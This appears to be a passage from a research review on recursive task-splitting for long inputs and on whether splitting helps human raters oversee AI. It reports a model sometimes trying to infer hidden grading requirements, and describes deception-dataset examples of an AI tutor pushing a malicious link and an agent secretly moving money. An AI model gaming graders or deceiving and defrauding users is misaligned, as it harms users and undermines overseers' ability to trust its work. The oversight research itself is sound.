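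Two of the three newer systems produce a number as their final output, so they can combine lower-level answers by arithmetic, without a model that might misread or drop one. Anthropic's reviewers need a description of what a user did, which a model has to write, and the citations let them check it.

Using a tree only for review or measurement avoids the shifting inputs that Wu and colleagues had during training. Anthropic's summarizer, for example, stays the same until the company replaces it. Mistakes also do less harm. A false alarm about a user takes some of a reviewer's time, and a wrong grade on one of 416 leaves barely changes a score. In training, a model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly.

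The same scores would be less trustworthy as training rewards. A model trained to maximize FActScore could learn to write short biographies full of trivial facts. PaperBench hides its grading requirements from the agents so that they can't target those instead of replicating the paper, but Starace and colleagues can't rule out loopholes because there are so many requirements. Hiding the requirements may not be enough during training, because a model gets many attempts to infer them, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes tried to do.

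## Models that split long tasks for themselves

OpenAI's book project cut every novel at roughly the same intervals, regardless of what the reader wanted to know. Newer systems let the model decide where to cut. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one such design for inputs of ten million tokens or more, and cites the book project as an earlier method built for one kind of task.

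A recursive language model is an ordinary language model inside a program that keeps the input out of its context window. It works as follows:

1. The program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session.
2. The main model receives the question and a few facts about the input, such as its length, but not the input itself.
3. The model writes code. The code can print a passage, search for a word, cut the input into pieces, or send a piece to a model with a question about it.
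4. The program runs the code and keeps the results in variables. If the code prints a long text, the main model sees only the beginning.
5. The model writes more code until it has an answer, which it can type out itself or return as a variable.

One of the test questions described a vegetable stew and a town festival named after it, and asked who had won a beauty pageant at the festival. The input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 guessed likely words, including the names of Philippine dishes, and wrote code to search for them. It found a promising article, had a second model read it, and got back the name Maria Dalmacio. After two more calls to check the name, it returned the correct answer, and the whole run cost eight cents.

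Many coding agents can also search files and call other models, but a recursive language model makes its calls from inside the code, so a two-line loop can start a thousand of them. An agent that has to write out each request in words can make only a few. A recursive language model can also return a variable as its answer, which allows the answer to be longer than the model could write in a single output.

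### Comparing all pairs among 1,000 entries

Suppose the input is 1,000 quiz questions, each from a different user, and the task is to list every pair of users who both asked about a place. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. A keyword search won't find the right users, because a question can be about a place without naming one. A recursive language model might write this:

```
labels = {}
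for batch in split(entries, 100):                 # 10 batches
    labels.update(ask_model("Label each question", batch))
places = [user for user in labels if labels[user] == "place"]
answer = all_pairs(places)
```

Ten calls label all the questions. If 200 users asked about a place, the last line produces 19,900 pairs in a fraction of a second. A model that reads the input directly would have to keep track of 1,000 labels and then write out all 19,900 pairs itself.

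The shortcut works because each pair depends only on two labels. If the task were to find entries that contradict each other, labels would not be enough, and comparing every pair would take 499,500 calls. Even at an assumed tenth of a cent per call, that would cost about $500. The model would have to narrow down the candidates first, and it would miss any contradictions in the pairs it dropped.

### Results on four long tasks

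Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four tasks:

- **Code:** multiple-choice questions about large collections of program files.
- **Research:** questions like the one about the festival, which require facts from several of 1,000 documents.
- **Labels:** questions about how often each type of question occurs in a long list, such as whether more of them ask for a number or a definition.
- **Pairs:** tasks like the example above, on the same kind of list.

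All the methods in this table used GPT-5 except Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1. The scores are out of 100.

| | Code | Research | Labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Direct reading | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code agent with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
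| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The paper's main results, for the version with one level of sub-calls, are median relative gains of 26% over compaction (an agent that summarizes its history when its window fills up), 130% over the code agent with sub-calls, and 13% over Claude Code. The gains varied widely between tasks. Compared with Claude Code, the score was the same on code, 9% higher on research, 17% higher on labels, and almost nine times as high on pairs. The comparison with Claude Code also used different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the method.

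The results of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, are harder to attribute to a difference in models because it also used GPT-5. With the input in a file, OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive model on two tasks and slightly worse on a third. Calculated the same way, the recursive model's median gain over OpenCode would be about 2%.

Direct reading scored zero on the research questions because the documents didn't fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. Its failure on the pairs question is more informative because those inputs filled only about an eighth of the window, so GPT-5 could read the whole list but couldn't do the amount of work the question required.

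The version without sub-calls did almost as well as the full one on the code and research tasks. Most of the benefit on those tasks came from keeping the input outside the context window and searching it with code. Calling other models made a clear difference on the label and pair tasks, where the answer depends on the meaning of nearly every line.

Adding levels of sub-calls raised GPT-5's score on pairs from 58.0 to 76.0 but lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on labels from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's worse results at greater depths to errors in its code, which it had more chances to make with each added level.

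### When direct reading does better

The most recent large comparison found that recursion helped on one task out of four. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, gave models inputs that fit in their windows and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that newer versions have since replaced:

| | Direct reading | Recursive | Agent with files and a command line |
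|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five people who meet every condition | 58% | 44% | 42% |
| Find the 15 memos that contradict others | 44% | 92% | 100% |
| Trace an eight-step program through old records | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Find the programs that do the same thing | 44% | 2% | 42% |
| Average | 60.0% | 53.5% | 68.0% |
| Average cost per question | $0.82 | $4.30 | $0.82 |

In the last task, labels weren't enough. There were 200 programs, and so 19,900 possible pairs, and many programs differed from each other in only one small detail. The recursive model sensibly began by using its calls to sort the programs by purpose, but each group still contained many near-copies, which left too many candidates for the final comparison. Splitting shortened each call's input but didn't make that comparison much easier.

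On the memos, recursion was more than twice as accurate as direct reading, but the agent with files was more accurate still, at a twelfth of the cost of recursion. The agent collected the facts into a table and checked them with one program. This fits the earlier results for OpenCode, where code accounted for much of the apparent benefit of recursion.

Weaker models generally gained more. GLM-5.3 averaged 9.5% with direct reading and 27.0% with recursion, although the agent with files again did better, at 42.5%. Similarly, in fact-checking, splitting claims helped weak checkers more than strong ones.

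A small replication had similar results. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran 20 of the label questions on two open models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the list directly, 60.0 with one level of sub-calls and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to improve from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but Wang found that it had scored zero because it gave the correct answers inside long explanations, which the scoring program rejected.

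Wang also asked the models to find a "magic number" hidden in a long text. Both models were right every time when they read the text directly. With two levels of sub-calls, DeepSeek got 70% right, and the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. In one case, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Small differences mean little with 20 questions and one run per condition, but these differences are large.

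Splitting can also separate facts that need to be read together. *SEER* (2026), which presents a competing method, points out that questions about a single document often depend on several linked passages, and that handling those passages in separate calls can lose the connections between them. OpenAI's book summarizer had the same weakness, though a model that chooses its own pieces can go back for a passage it missed.

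Even for reasoning problems with short inputs, the choice of split matters a great deal, and GPT-5.2 was more reliable at carrying out a good plan for splitting the work than at coming up with one. Zhang and colleagues gave the model problems made of many connected steps. Recursion raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. The researchers then wrote instructions on how to divide such problems, solve the parts in order and check each answer before using it. With these instructions, the model scored higher than it had with direct reasoning in every subject, reaching 32.0% on mathematics.

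### Compaction

An AI agent that works for hours fills its context window with the files it has read, the commands it has run, and the mistakes it has corrected. When the window is nearly full, compaction replaces this history with a summary, from which the agent continues. If the window nearly fills again, the agent summarizes that summary along with everything since.

Compaction is incremental updating applied to an agent's work instead of a book, and it carries the same risk of losing early details. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and tells it at the start not to change a certain file. After three compactions, the summary may describe the bug in detail but omit the instruction. The agent can reread a file if the summary still shows that the file matters, but the instruction may not be recorded anywhere else.

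Zhang and colleagues argue that compaction relies on some early details being safe to forget, and they are not when the answer depends on details throughout the input. The 26% is less direct evidence for this than it seems, because both kinds of list fit in GPT-5's window. The agent may have had little to compact, and its scores on the lists were almost the same as those for direct reading. The research questions are a better test because the agent had to compress millions of tokens. It scored 70.5 on them, while the recursive model, which could always return to the original documents, scored 91.3.

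Compaction can outperform recursive language models. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on the same research benchmark, using a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, limited to 32,000 tokens of context. The paper's own method came first with 59.4%. The best existing method, with about 53%, was a form of summarization modelled on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and it scored higher than recursive language models. One likely reason is that a recursive model must write good code to read its input, and Zhang and colleagues found that small models struggled with this.

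### What recursion can do in principle

Recursion also has a mathematical argument in its favor, given by Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. They study a model with two extra operations, call and return. A call suspends the current context and opens a fresh one for a subtask. A return discards the subtask's context and passes only the answer back. Subtasks can make calls of their own, so many contexts may be suspended at once, but the model reads only the current one.

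Yang and colleagues prove that this approach can divide any computation into subtasks that need very little context. For a computation of T steps, each context holds the original input plus text whose length grows only with the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles that extra text. A model that writes all its work in one sequence needs an exponentially longer context.

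Summaries help a model that works in a single sequence, but they can't let it do everything a recursive model can. For example, a program that works out whether a player can force a win in a board game tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. At every level, it has to keep track of the moves it hasn't tried. If the search goes deep enough, the list of unfinished positions is too long for the context window. A summary must either keep the whole list or leave out positions the program still has to check. A recursive model keeps each unfinished position in its own suspended context and resumes it when the call below returns an answer.

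If the context can grow polynomially with the input's length, a single sequence with ideal summaries can solve the problems in the complexity class PSPACE, which need only a polynomial amount of memory. With the same context limit, deep recursion can solve the problems in EXPTIME, which take up to an exponential amount of time. Most researchers believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

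The theorem has limited relevance to practical systems because it requires very deep recursion. Yang and colleagues also prove that recursion with a fixed number of levels is no more powerful than ideal summaries. Zhang and colleagues used three levels at most, so their advantage over compaction on the research questions must come from something else, such as the details that real summaries lose. Deep recursion may also repeat the same subtask many times, so a system with a small context can still require an enormous amount of computation.

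The theorem also assumes that each context has room for the original input. It concerns the space a model needs for its work, and Yang and colleagues note that recursion can't shorten a text that a call has to read. If a model must read a whole novel to notice a slow change in a friendship, recursion doesn't reduce that reading. The proof shows that a suitable division exists for any computation, but it gives no method for finding one for a task such as writing a good report on climate policy.

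Their experiments used problems with a known way to divide them. They trained three small models on the records of a program that solves Go positions on a 4 × 4 board. On new positions, the recursive model reproduced the program's full search 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one sequence and 71.0% for one that could erase its work and keep summaries. On searches longer than any in training, the three models succeeded 38.5%, 1.0% and 5.6% of the time, respectively.

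*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up paper, examines why separate contexts help on longer problems. It found that on problems like those in training, a model working in a single sequence does as well as a recursive one once it has enough examples. Separate contexts help when the problems change. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit each time. The intermediate results are 4 and 6, and the answer is 7. A model with every step in its context could learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to match the answer throughout training, and would lose accuracy when the two no longer matched. A recursive model working on the final addition has the 6 in its context but not the 4, so there are fewer misleading patterns for it to learn.

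The argument depends on each subtask being answerable from its own description alone. This condition holds for arithmetic but often not for novels. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, the meaning of the request for a dance depends on the rest of the chapter.

### A million steps without an error

A model can make errors more often as a long task goes on. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, even though the models had the plan and all the facts they needed. The models' own earlier mistakes, which stayed in their context, caused part of this drop.

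Because errors compound, small improvements in per-step accuracy also matter more than they appear to. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete about ten times as many steps before an error becomes likely. Current agents fall well short of both figures on harder stages of work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks with successive stages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each stage it reached about 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six stages, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%.

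In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went to the other extreme and gave every step to a separate model call. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

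Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now outdated model, contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the new position, which went into the next call. No call included the earlier history, so a long record of mistakes could not mislead the model.

For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because in trial runs these were often signs that the model had become confused. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is:

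```
1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is effectively zero. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the whole run then succeeds 99.9% of the time. The real run had no errors, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This is a remarkable result for a weak model, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and a short program could have found every move. The positions of the disks also provide all the information needed for the next call. Few tasks have such a compact state, and a summary of half a novel certainly doesn't contain everything needed to summarize the rest.

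Voting removes only mistakes that vary between attempts. If every copy of a model misreads a request for a dance as a marriage proposal, the wrong answer will win by three votes. Meyerson and colleagues say a central question is whether some important problems can't be divided this finely. In early trials, they also had models decide how to split a task, by voting on ways to break up the multiplication of large numbers, and they report promising results.

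### What the record of calls offers an evaluator

Meyerson and colleagues also expect safety benefits. A call with one narrow job needs little information and little power, so developers can restrict and audit it more easily. This is plausible for a system with a fixed plan and tiny steps, but it doesn't necessarily hold for a model that chooses its own steps.

In OpenAI's book project, the smallest pieces were a page and a half long, short enough for a labeler to judge in a few minutes. A recursive language model chooses its pieces to get a better answer, and they can be as large as the models it calls can handle. Zhang and colleagues tell GPT-5 in its instructions that each call can take about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of an average novel in OpenAI's project. Checking the model's work on one such piece may therefore be as hard for a person as checking the summary of a whole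 book was in that project.

The program can still keep a full record of the code and the calls, which would help an evaluator a great deal for some tasks. In the example of 1,000 quiz questions, she can read the five lines of code to confirm that the loop covers every entry, then check a random hundred labels by hand. If 2% of the users on the final list don't belong there, about 4% of the pairs will be wrong. In under an hour, she can estimate the quality of an answer with 19,900 pairs, because the pieces are small, anyone can judge them, and code she has read turns them into the answer.

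The record also shows what the model didn't read. In the search for the pageant winner, the code scanned all 1,000 documents for certain words, and a model then read one article, which is enough to confirm a name. If the model had reported that no document contradicts the article, the record would show that it had no basis for saying so. This would be much harder to notice for an evaluator who had only a summary of the documents.

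Other records would help less. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made thousands of calls for one simple question, more than anyone would read. In one run on the pairs task, it labeled the entries, built a complete list of pairs and stored it in a variable. It then repeated the work five times and wrote out a different answer, which was wrong. An evaluator who checked only the labels could have found nothing wrong, because catching the error required noticing that the answer didn't come from the stored list. Whenever the main model writes the conclusion itself, the record shows what information the model had but not how the model used it.

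A correct answer doesn't prove that the record of the work is sound. In the Go experiment, the model that wrote everything in one sequence named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but only 81.6% of its attempts had both the right winner and a valid search. The recursive model scored 96.9% on this stricter test. Yang and colleagues could measure the difference because a program can check every move in Go. For a legal argument or a research plan, someone with the right expertise would have to check each step, and the record wouldn't help them find questions the model left out.

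Training could make the record more or less useful, depending on what developers reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about a thousand recursive runs from a larger one, which raised its scores by a median of 28%. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, and corrected common formatting errors. No person judged whether the questions in the calls were good or the answers correct, so a run with careless steps and a good final score could enter the training data.

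## Whether splitting a task helps people judge it

Longer context windows do not remove the limit on people's ability to judge a task. Two studies from 2026 tested directly whether splitting the task eases that limit. In both, a model split a task into parts, and paid raters answered some of the parts or checked the model's answers to them.

### Giving people the parts a model is unsure of

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions, most of them from sets on which a model beats people without special training. Some require a web search, a long story or graduate-level science. Others show a conversation with an AI assistant and ask whether its behaviour is suspicious. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. In the main comparison, it got 68.9% of the test questions right, while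 the majority answer of three people was right on 49.9%.

Their method, subtask delegation, has four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
3. A person has to answer every subtask with a confidence below 0.8 and may correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

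The researchers tried this on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, since human help should be worth most there. They used some of these to tune the system and reported results for the other 122. Converted from percentages into numbers of correct answers, the results were:

| | Questions | People alone | With subtasks | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (linked facts) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
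| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and everyday judgement) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 (35.2%) | 36 (29.5%) | 46 (37.7%) |

The paper highlights gains of 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains amount to eight more correct answers, but there were fifteen fewer on the other datasets. Over the full test set of 952 questions, a system that took the model's answer unless its confidence was low scored 69.2% with subtask delegation, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of about three questions.

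FACTS Search is the clearest success. Its questions combine several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Each fact can be looked up separately, and GPT-5-mini passed almost half of the subtasks to people, who could search the web. The combined answers beat those from either the people or the model alone.

People contributed little to the gain on QuALITY. Over 30 questions, GPT-5-mini was confident about nearly every subtask and handed only about one in 200 to people. The final answers were correct exactly as often as the model's own.

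Many GPQA Diamond problems required satisfying several chemical constraints at once, so the subtasks were not independent. For some questions, the model answered every subtask itself with a confidence of at least 0.9 and still got the final answer wrong. The size of the drop is doubtful, though, because the correct option always came first on the screen. People picked the first option 38% of the time instead of the expected 25%, which probably inflated the scores of people working alone.

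### When the parts leave out the question

The paper's introduction reports no improvement on deception, but its tables show a score of zero on all three datasets. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered them all itself, and none of them covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously.

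Xu and colleagues conclude that the model split up the topic of the conversation and lost the question of whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. Even perfect answers about groundcover could not have settled that question. Getting all 17 yes-or-no questions wrong is also far worse than guessing, so the combining step probably often produced something that did not answer the question. The result is therefore better evidence about this way of splitting than about the ability to spot deception of people, who got nine of the 17 right when working alone.

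A better split would not have fixed every problem. On the deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so a system that gets help only when the model's confidence is low will not get it at the right times.

### A version that states the purpose of each part

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised method with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have also replaced. The model first writes out the overall objective, then how each subtask relates to it. It measures its confidence by answering a subtask several times and counting how often the answers agree. If it is confident, it fills in an answer that the rater can edit. Otherwise, it leaves the subtask blank for her to complete. It can then split unresolved parts further or propose a final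 answer, which she reviews.

The study covered 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which statements about a culture were true. In all, 416 people gave 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

Raters' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with subtasks. It rose by about 11 points on transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a dataset on which the earlier method had scored zero. Stating the purpose may have kept raters from losing sight of the question of deception, although the earlier test had only six SHADE-Arena items and used a different model. But the assisted raters scored 71.7% on those transcripts, the same as Gemini on its own. On test questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently, raters' accuracy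 rose from 37.9% to 72.4% with subtasks, again matching Gemini's.

Comparing answers item by item gives stronger evidence that raters followed the model than equal scores do, since raters and the model could score the same while being right on different items. The raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points on items Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items it got wrong.

### More right answers and fewer corrections

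Suppose the study had contained 100 items. At the rates Shi and colleagues report, Gemini would get about 63 right and 37 wrong, and the raters would do as follows:

| | Without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Gemini is right (63 items) | 49 | 57 |
| Right where Gemini is wrong (37 items) | 13 | 8 |
| Total right | 62 | 65 |
| Items that either the raters or Gemini get right | 76 | 71 |

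Assisted raters get three more items right than unaided raters, but they correct five fewer of Gemini's mistakes. A developer who already has Gemini's answers gains nothing when a person agrees with a correct one, so the raters can help only on the 37 items Gemini gets wrong. If the developer could always tell whether to believe Gemini or the rater, the combined answers would be right on 76 items with unaided raters and 71 with assisted raters.

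No developer can always tell whether to use the human's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between them, mostly by comparing confidence, and on average these did slightly worse than always using whichever source was better overall. But assistance that removes people's corrections of the model lowers the best result any such method could reach.

The same loss would affect training. If the raters' verdicts were used as rewards, unaided raters would penalize 13 of the model's 37 mistakes and assisted raters would penalize eight. Assisted raters would also approve more of the answers the model already gives, including wrong ones.

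Unaided raters correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe detailed robot plans, while raters with subtasks refused 84.9%. The share of unsafe plans let through therefore rose from about 10% to 15%. Raters with subtasks were more accurate on safe plans, so an overall score could hide this increase.

### Answers already filled in

On the questions about cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and it left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The method was meant to give people the uncertain parts, but on this dataset they mostly reviewed answers the model had already written.

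In one task, raters chose the better of two replies to a writer who worried that streaming was changing the art. The person who had the original conversation preferred reply A, and so did all three unaided raters. Gemini's subtasks covered which reply validated the concern with more empathy and which was better overall, and it filled in B for both. Its output also mentioned that the replies shared most of their text, which might have counted against B, but drew no conclusion from this. The split looked like careful reasoning, though each step restated the model's preference. All three assisted raters chose B, and they took longer than the unaided raters.

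Raters also over-relied on the model when the researchers did not split the task. In another condition, raters saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, and their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Xu and colleagues had earlier shown people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, and people adopted one of them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. In each case people saw the model's answers, and this may do more harm than splitting the task.

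Leaving subtasks blank is not enough by itself to lead raters to the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was right, but the three raters did not see it, only a few filled-in facts and some blanks. Each rater started from a different fact, such as the birth year of a different Dane, and arrived at a different wrong director.

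Shi and colleagues warn that none of these differences is an estimate of the assistance's effect, because they collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, against 43 with subtasks, so a few people's habits could account for some of that difference. The comparison also uses answers Gemini produced on its own, which may differ from those it produced in a session with a rater.

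Small gains are especially unreliable. A program that read the answers to the culture questions initially discarded a quarter of the unaided ratings because of their format, but almost none of the ratings given with subtasks. This error produced most of the method's apparent advantage on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. A similar flaw could easily produce an overall gain of two points. A fall of 14 points on the model's mistakes is harder to explain this way, particularly since a different model and a different form of help produced a similar fall.

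### Research that has no answer key

Both studies could score their raters because the questions had known answers. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is reliably flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. People can recognize a bus in a picture, for example, even though nobody can easily define what makes a picture show one. But a whole field could be wrong about whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a much more capable one.

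Nineteenth-century physicists made a similar mistake. They widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. They could wait for that correction without serious harm, but developers who wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe may release it before anything exposes the mistake.

Training a model on human approval makes the reviewers' job harder, because it removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones they miss. The model may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. In an example from the paper, an AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to that model. A reviewer could check the method and the statistics without thinking to look at the file name.

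People already have trouble judging AI work in ordinary programming. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, regardless of how often they found the defect. Splitting the task would have helped them only if one of the parts had required them to produce that evidence.

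Combining the parts is still a separate problem, because papers that support the same conclusion may share a doubtful assumption. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would leave less to combine, but they would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance.

Raters can also share an error that comes from the assistant. If three raters are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. If all three follow the same filled-in answer, the majority is wrong as often as that answer is, and adding more raters who follow it makes the verdict look better supported without making it more reliable.

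### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Some tasks need several kinds of expertise at once and can't be split into parts that individual experts could solve. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose leaving such a task whole and having each expert judge only the answers in their own field. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the illness isn't a heart disease. This verdict shows that a model which answered "heart disease" is wrong, even though it doesn't identify the right answer.

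The method needs a question with K possible answers and one specialist for each. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks her only whether the correct answer is the one in her field. If she says yes, the developer knows the correct answer. If she says no, the developer knows that one answer is wrong, and can check how often the model avoids such answers.

Suppose the model is right with probability A. When it is wrong, it has one chance in K − 1 of landing on the particular wrong answer that the specialist ruled out. If q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer, then:

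```
1 - q = (1 - A) / (K - 1)
A     = (K - 1) × q - (K - 2)
```

When each question has four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The developer can therefore estimate the model's accuracy without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

To match the precision of ordinary labels, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels that only rule out an answer, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many for four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, and 71 times as many for 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues had a case close to the second example, a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, and the estimates from ruled-out answers alone varied widely. Adding a few ordinary labels worked better.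 They also used the ruled-out answers as a signal for improving systems of AI agents, which then beat several systems designed by hand.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the labels from the known answers, so they tested the arithmetic but not whether real experts can rule out answers reliably. The method gives an average over many questions and can't show whether a particular answer is right. It also requires a list of options. An engineer can confirm that a bug isn't in her component, but in a safety assessment, no list of components is sure to include the flaw.

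### The case for further trials

Neither 2026 study tested splitting under the best conditions, because the raters were not specialists and a small or fast model chose the parts. Xu and colleagues suggest several fixes. The model could first identify the type of task. For deception, each subtask would then be to check whether the assistant's behaviour in one stretch of conversation fits its stated goal. The model could also stop at five or six subtasks and always include the one that decides the answer, since for the logic puzzles it had translated each statement into symbols but left out the step of solving them. Another option is to keep the conversation whole and highlight the suspicious passages.

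There is also evidence that, with the right kind of help, people still correct the AI's mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker splits each sentence into claims, searches for evidence on each claim, selects quotations, and reasons to a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was 60.5% accurate and unaided people were 71.3% accurate, so giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

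The total rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's explanations, confidence and verdicts led them to rely on it too much. In this design, the model splits the task to find evidence, and a person still judges the whole sentence.

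Rishub Jain led this study and both of the 2026 studies, so support from other teams is useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people detected fewer of an AI's errors when it explained its answers. But when the answer was a list or a summary, people who saw only retrieved passages were somewhat less accurate than people who had the full document.

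Having people work through the steps themselves might also reduce over-reliance. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), participants checked a claim by working through model-generated subtasks. Jain and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that this can reduce blind trust but may lead people to reject good advice.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that experts can judge easily, so that the correct verdict is known. Such a trial could randomly assign raters to see the same items whole, split with every part left blank, or split with the model's answers filled in. Experts could write some of the splits, as they did for PaperBench, to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of splitting badly. The most important measure would be the share of the model's mistakes that people correct, reported with the time they took.

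Such a trial would also have to last longer than one session. Jain and colleagues found that as their raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict began to do harm.
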